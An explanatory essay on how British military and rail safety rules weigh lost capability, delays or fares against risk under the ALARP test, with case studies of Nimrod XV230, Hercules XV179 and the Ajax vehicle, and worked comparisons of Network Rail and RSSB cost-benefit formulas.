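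For military aircraft, the type of harm can also determine whether a risk goes to the Secretary of State. Issue 9 of RA 1210, the Ministry of Defence's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)*, covers risks of "societal concern", such as an accident that kills many people at once and could provoke a political response. A senior duty holder must own any such risk. Before the senior duty holder accepts it, the Secretary of State and the head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety regulator, should be told at the same time.

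The chain may be too slow during active operations, so DE&S gives the leading role to the Chief of the Defence Staff or the authorised deployed commander, with DE&S in support. The urgency of the operation and the risk of continuing determine how quickly decisions are made, and both must be balanced against the consequences of withdrawing the capability.

The two DE&S leaflets give the operational imperative different roles. In 2013, DE&S treated it as part of a case for declaring the risk ALARP. On the 2024 form, a DE&S director states that DE&S is "unable to declare" the risk ALARP and tolerable when the forces use the equipment as designed. The user may then decide that the operational imperative justifies the risk anyway. The 2024 version is more candid, because nobody has to describe a risk as low as reasonably practicable while waiting for a reasonably practicable fix. But it raises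 a harder legal question, because the 1974 Act requires the employer to do what is reasonably practicable and has no general exception for military need.

DE&S partly closes the gap in a footnote to the 2024 leaflet, where it says that "reasonably practicable" must take account of a precaution's effect on capability. A user who relies on that footnote could conclude that the risk is ALARP after all, because the forces would lose too much capability if they stopped using the equipment.

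### Exemptions from safety law

The Act applies to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces within Great Britain. According to HSE's *Applying health and safety legislation to the Ministry of Defence and cadets*, the Secretary of State can claim exemption from some requirements in the interests of national security, but rarely does so.

Regulation 20 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* allows the Secretary of State to sign a certificate exempting the armed forces from requirements of those regulations, including the duty to make a suitable risk assessment. The certificate may include conditions and a time limit, and the Secretary of State can revoke it at any time. It doesn't exempt the forces from the general duty in the 1974 Act.

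The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a law may not fully apply to defence. A disapplication is written into the law itself, an exemption is a formal written authorisation not to comply with part of it, and a derogation relaxes a requirement for practical or operational reasons. *JSP 815 Annex B* (2026), for example, describes a committee that considers exempting operational military vehicles from road rules on construction, weight and lighting.

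Even when an exemption applies, the ministry's own policy requires arrangements that are, so far as is reasonably practicable, at least as good as those the law would have required. The ministry applies the same policy overseas where British legislation doesn't extend. An exemption therefore leaves largely the same test in place as policy, although breaching the policy doesn't have the same legal consequences as breaking the law.

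The ministry also faces weaker enforcement than a private employer, because HSE can't prosecute it under the 1974 Act. The most serious step HSE can take against it is a Crown censure, a formal finding that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction. However, individual officers and civil servants can be prosecuted, and for some offences imprisoned. A duty holder who signs for a risk may therefore face greater legal penalties than the department that needed the capability.

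### Combat immunity and *Smith*

Combat immunity is a legal defence under which people actually engaged in armed combat are not liable for negligent acts or omissions. A commander can't declare it in advance to suspend the duty of care. The Ministry of Defence tells its staff that the ministry can argue the defence only after someone has brought a claim, when a court can examine the circumstances.

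The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), which concerned three deaths and two serious injuries in Iraq. In one incident, a British tank fired on another, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt. According to the court's press summary, *Allbutt and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the claimants alleged that the ministry had failed to equip the tanks properly or to train soldiers adequately to recognise friendly vehicles. The other two deaths happened when improvised bombs destroyed Snatch Land Rovers. The families argued that proper equipment, such as vehicles with medium armour, would have prevented these two deaths.

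The ministry asked the court to throw out the claims before trial. Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* reports that the ministry lost by four to three and that Lord Mance, who had questioned gross disproportion in *Baker*, dissented. The majority let the negligence claims proceed, along with claims under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The ministry's current policy adopts a summary from the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, under which combat immunity covers actual or imminent armed conflict but not failures at "the earlier stage of planning and preparation".

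This matters for unfixed equipment because somebody usually decides to keep it in service well before a battle. An official who delays new armour for a year is planning and preparing, even if a soldier later dies under fire for lack of it. The ministry would struggle to rely on combat immunity for that decision.

The New Law Journal reported that the court in *Smith* left the extent of any duty, and whether the ministry had breached it, for trial. Lord Hope, who gave the lead judgment, warned courts against imposing an "impossible" or "disproportionate" burden under Article 2. A trial judge could therefore accept that the forces had good military reasons to use an imperfect vehicle, but would want to know what those reasons were.

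The claims in *Smith* were for damages after the event, and the majority left combat immunity in place for combat itself. Many commentators nevertheless thought the court had gone too far. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reported one observer's view that the judgment effectively destroyed the immunity and might even lead to soldiers seeking injunctions to halt operations. A stronger objection is that a commander who expects a lawsuit will become too cautious. The record-keeping called for in the leaflets partly answers this, since a commander who recorded a clear reason at the time has less to fear from a trial.

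### Can an imperative become permanent?

One objection to allowing use "until the fix is ready" is that the fix may never come. Suppose that, with interim controls in place, banning the helicopters from flying at night would prevent £0.4m of harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 5, the duty holder may refuse the ban if the night missions are worth more than £2m a year. If they are worth £15m a year, a two-year wait sets £30m of missions against £4m of weighted harm, and a ten-year wait sets £150m against £20m. The ratio is the same, so an argument that justifies a short wait also justifies a very long one.

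A long enough delay can make the fix no longer reasonably practicable. Suppose a new display costs £24m and would prevent £1m of harm a year. If the helicopters have ten years of service left, the display would prevent £10m of harm, and with a factor of 5 the ministry must fit it at any price up to £50m. If delays leave only four years of service, the limit falls to £20m, so the ministry may refuse to fit the display, and the team that caused the delay saves £24m.

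DE&S's rule on missed timetables is the best answer to this, because it penalises the people responsible for the delay. If the ministry runs late for lack of money, it loses the ALARP declaration and so should stop using the equipment. The rule's weakness is that the duty holder can then go back to the decision tree, fail the first two questions, and claim that exceptional circumstances prevail because the forces still need the helicopters. Although this test is stricter than the one before, the same people apply it to the same need.

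The 2024 referral form makes it easier to justify a budget decision as a military necessity. It lists "insufficient funds/resources" as a possible reason why a fix is impracticable, even though the ministry's own procedure forbids teams to use affordability as an excuse. A sensible explanation is that the form sends the problem to someone who can find the money. But if nobody does, the user can still tolerate the risk on the grounds of operational imperative.

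The other safeguards mostly make it harder to keep using the equipment without anyone noticing. Senior officers have to put their names to the decision, and under RA 1210 each new aviation duty holder should review the inherited risks and be personally satisfied with them. DE&S staff can report a neglected risk to any level of the organisation. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* for 2025–26 describes the authority as an independent regulator and accident investigator. The authority can examine the evidence from outside the chain of command that wants the equipment, but it is still part of the ministry, and its powers come from a charter issued by the Secretary of State. HSE is outside the ministry and can issue a notice to stop an activity, but the notice has no statutory force for a Crown body.

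A fixed expiry date would be a stronger protection than a review, because the forces would have to stop using the equipment by default and make a fresh case to continue, whereas a review can simply confirm what they are already doing. The Secretary of State can already put a time limit on an exemption certificate, but DE&S sets no maximum period for an operational imperative in either leaflet. The Nimrod aircraft and the Ajax armoured vehicle are better evidence of how such safeguards work under pressure than the wording of any form.

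## What happened when military programmes weighed capability against safety?

British forces lost a Hercules transport aircraft over Iraq in 2005 and a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. In late 2025 the Army had to stop using its new armoured vehicle, Ajax, because crews reported injuries. DE&S wrote its leaflet on operational imperatives in 2013, too late to bind the people who made decisions about the two aircraft. But the gross disproportion test was already decades old, and the leaflet's conditions are a fair guide to what a careful decision would have included, such as a defined need, interim precautions and a funded fix.

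### Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, but investigators had photographs and recording equipment to work from, according to the official summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire started shortly after the aircraft had refuelled in flight, when leaking fuel touched a hot air pipe, as the families' solicitors, Irwin Mitchell, explain in *Safety modifications in response to 2006 Nimrod crash*.

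In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, traced the hazard to the original hot air duct of about 1969, a second hot air system added about ten years later, and the permanent fitting of in-flight refuelling in about 1989. Engineers had first added in-flight refuelling in a hurry in 1982 to meet an urgent need in the Falklands War. That capability, and the part of the danger that came with it, stayed on the aircraft for another 24 years.

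The ministry had a chance to find the danger between 2001 and 2005, when its project team and BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that they did the work badly and missed the key dangers. Many people assumed the aircraft must be safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. With the fire risk so badly underestimated, the ministry had almost nothing to weigh against the value of in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for weakening the ministry's attention to airworthiness. Shortage of money therefore contributed by making it less likely that anyone would notice the hazard.

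AVweb's *Coroner* reports that Graham Knight, one of the bereaved parents, pointed to a BAE Systems recommendation from 2005, before the crash, to install fire detection equipment. He also said he had emails in which senior officers discussed fuel leaks. Fire detectors would have cost money and required some time in the hangar, but would hardly have affected what the aircraft could do. Detectors alone might not have saved the crew, because the RAF's board of inquiry listed the lack of fire suppression among the contributing factors.

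After the crash the ministry kept the fleet flying under restrictions. Crews stopped refuelling in the air and using the hottest air system. The restrictions reduced the fleet's capability somewhat, since a Nimrod that can't refuel in flight spends less time over the troops it is supporting. They also removed the circumstances in which XV230 had caught fire.

Andrew Walker, the coroner who held the inquest, did not think this was enough. In May 2008 he said that the Nimrod had not been airworthy at any time since it entered service in 1969. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*, he saw "no alternative" but to report to the defence secretary that the fleet should not fly until the risk was ALARP. His recommendation was not binding. The head of the Nimrod project team had already told the inquest that he didn't expect the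 risk to be ALARP until the end of 2008, so following the recommendation would have grounded the fleet for at least seven months. A BBC News analysis called the Nimrod's work in Iraq and Afghanistan "absolutely vital" to British and allied troops, and noted that no replacement was immediately available.

The ministry refused to ground the fleet. Bob Ainsworth, the armed forces minister, replied that the head of the RAF had reaffirmed that the Nimrod was airworthy, according to Christian Today's *Coroner says Nimrods not airworthy*. That answered Walker's point about airworthiness but not the one about ALARP, because an aircraft can be airworthy even if a reasonably practicable fix hasn't been made.

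Rough arithmetic suggests that the ministry had a stronger answer available. With the VPF of £1.636m from ORR's example, 14 lives come to about £23m. If the chance of losing another crew before the end of 2008 was one in a hundred, grounding the fleet would have had a safety benefit of about £0.23m. With a disproportion factor of 5, the ministry could have refused to ground the fleet if the lost missions were worth more than about £1.15m. Even at one chance in ten, the limit would have been only £11.5m, and seven months of surveillance for armies fighting two wars was almost certainly worth more than that. But a one-in-ten chance of losing 14 people might still have failed the separate test of whether the risk was tolerable.

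Uncertainty about the odds didn't justify leaving out the capability argument and relying on a general assurance of airworthiness. The ministry had just found out that its safety case was unreliable, so any new estimate it made deserved some suspicion, but that was a reason to have somebody else check the estimate.

The project leader's evidence also suggests that in 2008 the ministry expected the Nimrod's risk to become ALARP after the aircraft was modified. The ministry does not seem to have been using DE&S's later reasoning, under which the risk could have counted as ALARP until the fix was ready. On the ministry's view, the fleet was flying with a risk that everyone agreed was not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

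The modifications took longer than the project leader had expected. Some Nimrods based overseas still had their old hot air ducts in 2009. The ministry set 31 March, two years and seven months after the crash, as the date for withdrawing those aircraft until engineers had replaced the ducts. The aircraft closest to the operations apparently waited longest, which is understandable but left the crews doing the most valued work with the old parts.

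Much of the current safety system for military aircraft dates from this accident. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In his statement, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the new duty holder structure, a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, which became the MAA. DE&S still describes the creation of the MAA as among the most significant results of the review. The reforms addressed the failure before the crash, which was that people assumed the aircraft was safe. After the crash, the ministry knew about the hazard and had a strong military reason to keep flying, but it publicly defended doing so by saying that the aircraft was airworthy.

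### Hercules XV179

On 30 January 2005 insurgents shot down Hercules XV179 as it flew from Baghdad to Balad in daylight, at about 150 feet. An anti-aircraft round hit a fuel tank in the right wing. As a tank empties, fuel vapour mixes with air in the space above the fuel. This mixture exploded and blew the wing off, according to This Is Wiltshire's *Lyneham inquest Verdict due today*. Nine RAF personnel and one soldier died.

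Explosion-suppressant foam is a light, open mesh that fills a fuel tank and stops a flame from spreading through the vapour. According to FlightGlobal's *RAF determined to learn lessons from Hercules XV179*, the inquest heard that reports in 2002 and 2003 had warned the ministry that the wing tanks were vulnerable to enemy fire and had recommended fitting the foam. The ministry and the RAF had not fitted it, and a former Hercules pilot said the ten men would be alive if they had.

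The coroner, David Masters, called the failure to fit the foam "a serious systemic failure and a contributory factor" and said it had deprived the crew of an opportunity to survive, according to The Independent's *'Failures' led to Hercules deaths*. Ainsworth accepted that there had been "problems" in how the ministry handled the safety concerns, as BBC News' *'Failures' caused Hercules deaths* (2008) reported.

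Foam adds weight and takes up a little of the tank, so the aircraft carries slightly less fuel or cargo. Each aircraft is also out of use while engineers fit the foam. Whether this loss of capability could excuse leaving the foam out depends on the ministry's reason, because the defence rules treat the possible reasons very differently.

| Reason for not fitting foam | How the current defence rules would treat it |
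|---|---|
| Money | The price counts against the lives saved, but a shortage of funds is no excuse |
| Weight | Lost range or cargo counts as lost capability, and somebody has to estimate it |
| Time | Aircraft may fly until engineers fit the foam, if the work is funded and under way and crews take interim precautions |
| Availability | A shortage of foam is a reason for delay only; a shortage of spare aircraft is a temporary loss of capability |

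A finding of systemic failure fits every row of the table, so it doesn't show whether the ministry weighed capability, ignored the recommendation or ran out of money. Adams (2008), in *Hercules inquest*, reports that Masters criticised a "decision" not to fit the foam, which suggests that somebody considered fitting it. The coroner's finding establishes that the ministry had a warning and that the missing foam contributed to the deaths, but not that anyone used capability as a cover for delay.

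A change in the threat could also have changed the answer to the ALARP question, even with no new information about foam. Suppose, with invented odds, that each Hercules has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack in which foam would save ten people. At £1.636m a life, foam is worth about £16,400 a year for each aircraft, or £164,000 over ten years without discounting. With a factor of 5, the ministry must fit it at any price up to about £0.8m an aircraft. If the aircraft then starts flying low over Iraq and the odds rise to one in a hundred, the limit rises to about £8m. A refusal that was reasonable for a fleet flying mostly in peacetime could have become unreasonable when the fleet went to war. A new threat is at least as good a reason to reconsider a measure as an extended service life.

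These sums understate the case for foam because they leave out the value of the aircraft. A tank that doesn't explode may also save a transport plane worth many millions of pounds, and subtracting that expected saving would reduce the foam's net cost. Foam could easily be better for capability too, since keeping more of the aircraft a squadron needs may matter more than carrying a slightly smaller load on each flight.

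Masters also criticised a failure to pass on intelligence that insurgents had fired on two American helicopters in the same area earlier that day. If the crew had known, they could perhaps have taken another route or flown higher, with very little effect on the mission. Passing on the warning would have required a smaller sacrifice than the other precaution, and no engineering.

### Ajax

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The Army was supposed to be able to deploy a brigade with them by 2020, according to Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*. The hazard is noise and vibration inside the vehicle. The harm is easier to overlook than a fire or an explosion because no single journey kills anyone, and soldiers may not report it until they have lost some hearing.

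The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) examined early trials of the vehicle. Presenting the findings, the government told Parliament that noise and vibration in the trial vehicles exceeded the statutory limit (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2021). Expert advisers and soldiers had raised concerns. In a December 2018 safety notice, the ministry stated that the design needed upgrades to reduce vibration, but nobody acted on the notice. The ministry's safety cases also relied on General Dynamics' own calculations, which nobody had independently assured.

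The available precautions were to redesign the vehicle and to stop or limit the trials in the meantime. Either would have delayed Ajax, but the Army had no Ajax squadrons in 2018, so the delay would have affected only future capability. There is little sign that anyone weighed that loss against safety. According to the minister's summary, which Parallel Parliament (2021) also carries, the ministry had a culture of treating safety as less important than "cost and time". The Army didn't believe it might be harming people, particularly through vibration, because of a tacit expectation that soldiers can and should put up with such things. As of 9 December 2021, 17 people who had worked on Ajax were still under specialist outpatient care for their hearing, and another 40 had declined a hearing assessment.

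A statutory exposure limit also leaves less room for a capability argument than ALARP does, because an employer can't exceed it by showing that a quieter vehicle would cost too much or arrive too late. If the ministry believed it urgently needed to exceed the limit, the proper course was to seek a formal exemption that named the person responsible. Failing to act on a safety notice had the same practical effect as an exemption, but nobody had to make the case for it.

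*Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023), by the barrister Clive Sheldon, examined the programme more widely. The defence minister James Cartlidge said Sheldon had found "fragmented relationships" and "conflicting priorities", but had not found that anyone misled ministers or Parliament (BBC News, *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*). Cartlidge also said that staff were reluctant to raise genuine problems and senior officials were occasionally reluctant to listen (Forces News, *Ajax review highlights 'systemic, cultural and institutional problems' at MOD*). The ministry accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations outright and the other nine in principle. In the same Commons statement, Cartlidge recalled that the Defence Secretary had recently said the programme had turned a corner (*Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned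 Review*).

Ajax had safety problems again two years later. On 5 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for the programme, announced that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the point at which the Army can send a first squadron on operations. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that he had asked for safety assurances beforehand and that senior officials had given them in writing. They described the vehicle as "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*. On 22 November about 30 soldiers on Exercise Titan Storm reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. The ministry later put the number at 35.

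This time the ministry gave up the capability quickly. Pollard paused all training on Ajax within days and stopped trials in December. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reported that Pollard withdrew the declaration of initial operating capability in January 2026 and that the official in charge of the programme lost the post. A ministerial review had found that briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the safety risks.

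The pause raised the question of what the Army could do without Ajax. In December 2025 an MP asked whether Britain still met its NATO obligations without it. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, replied that a review was under way and that the war in Ukraine showed the need for a mix of armoured and uncrewed systems, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Carns later submitted a written correction to the record. In July 2026 Pollard told Parliament that the "strategic case" for Ajax still stood and that the capability was critical to the Army's plans for reconnaissance and strikes, as Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) records. That is a reason to finish the programme, but it does little to show how much the Army would lose by waiting another six months, which is the figure a duty holder would need.

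The best evidence on that loss came on 30 November 2026, when the ministry published a review by Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large engineering projects. Simcock concluded that the quality of the vehicles at the time of the declaration was "well short" of what operations would have required. They were unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. If so, the November 2025 pause took away very little that the Army could have used in a war. A duty holder who counted the loss as a working reconnaissance fleet would have overstated it, because the vehicles couldn't yet provide that capability.

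Stopping training and trials delays the point at which the Army can use a vehicle. That delay is a loss, but a much smaller one than losing a fleet already in service, and nobody was relying on Ajax in combat as troops in Afghanistan relied on the Nimrod. The exercise on Salisbury Plain would have had little chance of qualifying as an operational imperative under the DE&S leaflet.

Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He blamed optimism bias, poor communication and failures of listening and assurance. *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026) also reports that soldiers weren't listened to. Simcock noted that Sheldon had seen many of the same shortcomings, although the programme's leaders had all changed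 since.

This is a problem for a system that relies on senior people signing off on a risk. The day before the declaration, Pollard asked the programme's head, the two most senior officers in the Army, the commander of the Field Army and the National Armaments Director, and they reassured him. More signatures would not have helped, because the people signing believed the same faulty account. Testing the vehicles independently, or talking directly to the crews, would have been more useful.

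Pollard has also told MPs that the forces "must never compromise on safety", as Westminster Brief's *Ajax initial operating capacity* shows. Taken literally, this contradicts the ministry's own rule, ALARP, which allows some risks to remain. A minister can hardly be expected to explain that to Parliament after soldiers have been hurt. But if the official position is that safety always comes first, staff who trade it against the schedule have no reason to record the trade-off.

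Investigators have not found a single fault that would explain the injuries. The Army's own safety investigation concluded that several factors had combined, as Pollard (2026) reported in April. A panel of 51 independent experts agreed with the Army that Ajax is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it "within the correct parameters", and made 41 recommendations. But Simcock found the vehicles hard to maintain, and the panel's conclusion doesn't apply if a crew in the field can't keep a vehicle within those parameters.

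The Army had resumed limited training by the end of November 2026. Pollard says the next steps will depend on evidence "rather than artificial timelines", and General Dynamics has to report to his office every 30 days on the quality of its work. The ministry has also added £2.2bn to the budget, taking the total above £8bn. Most of the new money is for maintaining and operating the vehicles, and some is for a device that adjusts the tracks automatically and for making the crew more comfortable. Those improvements still have to pass their trials.

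## How does British rail guidance count slower, later or cancelled trains?

A railway loses fares when it slows or cancels trains, so part of the lost service already has a price, whereas the Army had no comparable figure for six months without Ajax. But lost fares don't measure what passengers lose. A commuter with no other way to travel will still buy a ticket even if the train gets them to work twenty minutes late, so the delay may cost the company nothing.

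The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates the safety and finances of Britain's railways, issued detailed guidance to its own staff in 2008 on which losses count. It revised the guidance in 2016 and withdrew it in March 2025. The industry now relies on guidance from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a research and standards body whose members include Network Rail and the train operators. ORR's view of the law had not changed. In its review, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), ORR called all the existing guidance "consistent and correct" but thought that having several versions might confuse people.

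### What ORR counted and what it left out

In 2016 ORR told its staff to expect a cost-benefit analysis to use the net cost to the duty holder. For lost train service, that worked as follows:

| Effect of a safety measure | How ORR treated it |
|---|---|
| Fares lost for as long as trains run slower | A cost |
| Compensation the duty holder pays for suspended services | A cost |
| Passengers' inconvenience that the duty holder doesn't pay for | Left out |
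| Passengers' spending on other transport that the duty holder doesn't pay for | Left out |
| Lower compensation for delays, because equipment fails less often | Subtracted from the cost, if significant |

Leaving out passengers' time can change whether a company must adopt a safety measure. Suppose a new speed limit delays 10,000 passengers a day by two minutes each, and 50 of them stop taking the train. At £8 a fare, the company loses £400 a day, or about £0.15m a year. The other passengers lose about 330 hours a day, which at an invented value of £10 an hour is about £1.2m a year. If the limit prevents £0.2m of harm a year and the disproportion factor is 3, the company may refuse it only if the sacrifice is more than £0.6m a year. ORR counts only the lost fares, so the company must slow its trains, but it could refuse if passengers' time counted too.

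The government does count passengers' time when it decides whether to build something. According to *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts*, part of the Department for Transport's guidance on appraising transport schemes, effects on users and providers, including time saved, typically make up most of the benefits. So saving two minutes per passenger could help justify a new line, but under ORR's rule it couldn't help justify leaving out a safety measure.

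ORR also expected companies to limit the loss of service by modifying trains when they were already in for maintenance, and track when it was already closed. If lost revenue was a strong reason for rejecting a measure, the company had to show that it would still reject the measure if the work were done during a planned closure. Suppose fitting a new device takes each train out of use for two days, at £20,000 per train per day in lost fares. For a fleet of 50 trains, the loss is £2m. If the company can fit the device during routine overhauls, it avoids most of that loss and can't use the full sum as a reason to refuse. The RAF could have reduced the loss from fitting foam to its Hercules aircraft in the same way. Scheduling doesn't reduce the loss from a permanent speed limit, which delays trains by the same amount every day.

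### How contracts turn delay into money

Network Rail, the public company that runs most of Britain's track and signals, doesn't sell train tickets. When it closes a line for a safety improvement, the train operators lose the fares. ORR's rule would let Network Rail ignore that loss if its contracts didn't require it to compensate the operators.

These contracts, called track access agreements, have two schedules that deal with lost service. Schedule 4 covers planned disruption. When Network Rail takes over a stretch of line, such as for engineering work, it compensates operators for lost revenue and some costs. Schedule 8 covers trains that are late or cancelled because of Network Rail or another operator, and compensates the affected operator for lost revenue.

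Suppose Network Rail closes a line for a weekend to improve a level crossing, where a road or path crosses the track. The work costs £300,000. The operator loses £100,000 in fares, and Network Rail compensates it under Schedule 4, so the total cost to Network Rail is £400,000. Adding the operator's loss as well would count the same fares twice and give £500,000. Passengers who take a replacement bus add nothing to the figure, unless the disruption puts some of them off travelling.

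Schedule 8 can lower the net cost of a safety measure. A new signal that fails less often may prevent accidents, and it also delays fewer trains. Network Rail then pays less compensation, and ORR expected it to subtract that saving from the signal's cost.

The accuracy of the payments therefore affects safety decisions. If Schedule 4 pays operators less than they lose, Network Rail underestimates the sacrifice and has to adopt some measures that it could otherwise refuse. If it pays them more than they lose, Network Rail can refuse measures too easily.

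### The 2008 dispute over savings

When ORR consulted the industry in the winter of 2007–08, Network Rail objected to compulsory netting off, which means subtracting a safety measure's commercial benefits from its cost. It wanted duty holders to decide whether to do this. ORR refused, reasoning that if a safety investment avoids other spending, the saving reduces the investment's cost. RSSB and others suggested leaving out costs and savings that a company couldn't estimate with confidence. ORR replied that companies should use estimates anyway and test the result with high and low values.

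ORR was right to refuse, because a company with a free choice could count the delays a measure causes and ignore those it prevents. Suppose new equipment costs £1m, causes £0.3m of disruption during installation and later saves £0.5m in delay payments. The net cost is £0.8m, but a company that left out the saving would put it at £1.3m. If the safety benefit is £0.4m and the factor is 3, the limit is £1.2m, so the company could refuse equipment that the law requires.

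Netting off can also make the legal duty too broad. RSSB raised the example of the European Railway Traffic Management System, a modern signalling system that should improve safety, though railways install it mainly to run more trains more reliably. Suppose a system like this costs £100m, saves £105m and prevents £1m of harm. Its net cost is below zero, so on a strict reading every railway would have a legal duty to install it for a very small gain in safety. To avoid this, ORR changed its text to say that it would not generally require a company to start a mainly commercial scheme for a small safety benefit. By 2016 it had added that a company choosing such a scheme should include any reasonably practicable safety improvements.

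### The 2008 dispute over other people's costs

Network Rail also suggested that a duty holder might consider the costs to other duty holders it has contracts with. ORR disagreed, saying that duty holders should count costs to themselves, including any compensation they pay, but not costs to others.

Passenger Focus, the passengers' watchdog, thought it seemed "odd" that ORR counted safety benefits to everyone but costs only to the duty holder. A single change to a train might also cost its owner, operator and maintainer money when only one of them was the duty holder. ORR replied that the law required this approach, since the test compares the net costs to duty holders with the safety benefits to society.

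This is a sound reading of *Edwards*, because the court had the mine owner in mind when it described the sacrifice. A practical argument for the rule is that a company shouldn't be able to refuse a precaution by pointing to inconvenience it doesn't intend to pay for. But the rule looks strange when the passengers who lose time are the same ones who become safer, because the analysis counts only their gain in safety.

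The rule would also work badly in defence, where missions earn no fares. The ministry's 2007 standard avoided this problem by counting lost capability directly. Arguably, the ministry bears that loss itself because it both owns and uses its aircraft. Trains are used by passengers rather than by the company that runs them, and ORR's rule counts passengers' losses only partly, through compensation.

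### Two formulas for the same measure

In 2024 ORR began reviewing how the industry weighs these costs. ORR and Network Rail jointly commissioned a separate study of Network Rail from the engineering consultancy Arup. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025) reported that Network Rail's calculation tool for level crossings did not net off savings in the way RSSB recommended.

Let *S* be the operating and maintenance savings a measure brings, with *C* its cost and *B* its safety benefit as before. The two methods of calculating the ratio of cost to benefit were:

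Network Rail's level crossing tool: *C* / (*B* + *S*)

RSSB's guidance: (*C* − *S*) / *B*

Arup gave no worked figures, so these are illustrative. If a measure costs £2m, saves £0.8m and has a safety benefit of £0.4m, Network Rail's formula gives 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. RSSB's gives 1.2 / 0.4, or 3. If the disproportion factor is 2, Network Rail would have to adopt the measure under its own formula but could refuse it under RSSB's.

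The formulas always agree on whether a measure passes an ordinary appraisal, because both ratios are above 1 exactly when *C* is greater than *B* + *S*. They disagree about how badly it fails. Network Rail's formula puts the savings in with the safety benefit, so the disproportion factor *D* multiplies both:

Network Rail's formula: refuse if *C* > *D* × *B* + *D* × *S*

RSSB's formula: refuse if *C* > *D* × *B* + *S*

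With a factor of 2, Network Rail's version counted a pound saved on maintenance as two pounds. The law gives extra weight to lives, and there is no reason to extend that weight to maintenance bills, so RSSB's formula is the right one. Network Rail's version was biased towards adopting safety measures, at least where they saved money.

It would err the other way if a measure slowed trains. Lost revenue is a negative saving, so a loss of £0.2m makes *S* equal to −0.2. Take a cheaper measure that costs £0.6m and has the same safety benefit of £0.4m, and suppose the disproportion factor is 3. As the lost revenue rises, the two ratios move apart:

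| Lost revenue | Network Rail's formula | RSSB's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| £0.1m | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| £0.2m | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| £0.3m | 6.0 | 2.25 |
| £0.39m | 60 | 2.48 |
| £0.4m | Undefined (division by zero) | 2.5 |
| £0.5m | −6.0 | 2.75 |

Under RSSB's formula, the railway has to adopt the measure in every row. Under Network Rail's, it could refuse the measure once lost revenue passed £0.2m, because each pound of lost fares counts as three pounds of cost. As the loss approaches the safety benefit, the ratio rises towards infinity, although the measure has become only slightly more expensive. Once the loss exceeds the benefit, the ratio is negative, so a spreadsheet set to accept any ratio below 3 would accept the measure however much fare revenue was lost.

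A negative ratio makes sense in RSSB's formula, where it means that the savings exceed the cost. Arup described Network Rail's formula only in connection with savings, and didn't report anyone using it for a loss. But a tool that uses Network Rail's formula isn't safe for assessing speed restrictions, and a user who had only ever entered savings might not notice the problem.

Network Rail planned to introduce a new general tool in March 2025 that would follow RSSB's guidance more closely. Arup noted that this tool is separate from the one for level crossings, so introducing it would not by itself correct the older formula.

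### RSSB's guidance after March 2025

RSSB's main guidance, *Taking Safe Decisions*, separates what the law requires from what a company chooses to do for commercial reasons. Jack (2017), writing for RSSB in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, explained that a company may voluntarily go beyond its legal duty because it sees a commercial advantage or dislikes a particular kind of risk. An Australian adaptation, RISSB's *Safe Decisions* (2016), lists performance alongside profit and reputation among the issues in these voluntary decisions.

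Performance can still enter the legal test. When ORR withdrew its own rules in March 2025, it described RSSB's rules as they stood then. Under those rules, only improvements in health and safety count as benefits, but performance costs and benefits, and direct costs that the measure avoids, are "potentially within the scope" of the analysis. The duty holder has to judge which of them relate directly to the measure.

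This is looser than ORR's old rule. ORR generally expected to see lost revenue from slower trains counted as a cost, while RSSB lets a company decide whether the loss is direct enough to count. Fares lost because of a permanent speed limit plainly qualify. It is less clear whether a company should count passengers it loses two years later because the line has a reputation for being slow. This discretion could bring back the problem that ORR dealt with in 2008 if companies routinely treated lost revenue as direct but not savings. They should at least apply the same standard to both.

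RSSB updated its guidance and calculation tool in July 2025. Before the update, RSSB said in *From risk to return* that it wanted its guidance to become the definitive source for the British railway and that it was working with ORR to avoid gaps. The current text is available to registered users on RSSB's *Safety-related cost-benefit analysis* page.

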